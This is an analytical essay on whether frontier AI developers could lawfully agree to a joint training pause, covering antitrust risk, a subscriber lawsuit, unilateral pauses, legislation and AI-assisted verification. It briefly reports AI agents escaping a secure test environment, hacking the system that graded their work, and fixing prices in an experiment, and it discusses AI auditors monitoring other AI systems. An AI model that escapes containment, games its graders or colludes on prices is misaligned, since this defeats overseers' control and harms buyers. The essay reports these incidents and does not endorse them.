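American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. A standard example is a deal between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint pause by AI developers looks much like one.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

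| Form of the pause | What holds a developer to it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor's power to trigger a pause | Moderate, since one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers sign a contract with one another | Duties and penalties they have all accepted | High, since a court may condemn it without weighing its benefits |
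| A statute requires the pause | The law | Largely removed |

The features that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. Safety may not be an accepted defence. The Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers ban bidding on price, even though the association argued that such bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risk, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

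Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They claim that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

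The plaintiffs have a point, because buyers pay for deals between sellers, as they did when AI agents fixed prices in Anthropic's experiment. But a catastrophe would also harm people who never buy a subscription, and competition for customers does nothing to protect them. The plaintiffs will also have to prove that there was an agreement. The executives' public replies to Amodei contained general support and, from Altman, a promise about evaluators. These replies may be too vague to count as a contract in restraint of trade, in which case rivals could not rely on them either.

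The companies disagree about how much antitrust risk matters. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. The accord only partly protects them from this risk, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that its promise of regular meetings to set standards may itself raise antitrust concerns.

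### Restraint without an agreement

Developers have sometimes paused training without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

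These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. However, they followed failures in the companies' own systems, which could have exposed them to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the companies had their own reasons to pause as well as protecting the public. Restraint is harder when a company's systems appear to be working and the danger comes from the pace of the whole industry. In 2023, an open letter asked every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

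Pledges can also make later legislation easier. According to GovAI, company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the European Union's AI Act. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the accord's principles. This is probably the pledges' most useful effect, because legislatures can copy practices that companies have already shown to be workable. But turning pledges into law can take a long time. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

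Government compulsion has already worked faster than voluntary agreements. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged it similarly capable, Fortune reported in July. Neither company needed to know what its rivals would do before it complied.

The companies also seem to doubt that private agreement will be enough, since they have asked for public rules in the July letter, Altman's call for a federal framework and Amodei's five principles. Cynics can reply that large companies like regulation that smaller rivals can't afford, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has warned against building such a "moat". That is a reason to look closely at the rules they propose, but it does not make a voluntary pledge any easier to enforce.

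### What AI agents could add

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for pacing AI development on the same day, so slow communication was not the obstacle. Felstead cites Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. AI agents could help by drafting and comparing many versions of those terms.

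AI systems might also help with verification. An AI auditor could read a company's training records and report only whether the company had kept within an agreed limit, which might reduce the need for redactions. But developers would then be relying on AI to monitor AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Human evaluators would have to check the auditor until its reliability was better established.

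Agents would help less with penalties and outsiders, since escrow binds only the companies that agree to use it. An agent could offer to pay a reluctant developer to join the pause, but no payment may be large enough if that developer expects to win the race. Even if the developer accepted, a court might treat the payment as companies paying a competitor not to compete.
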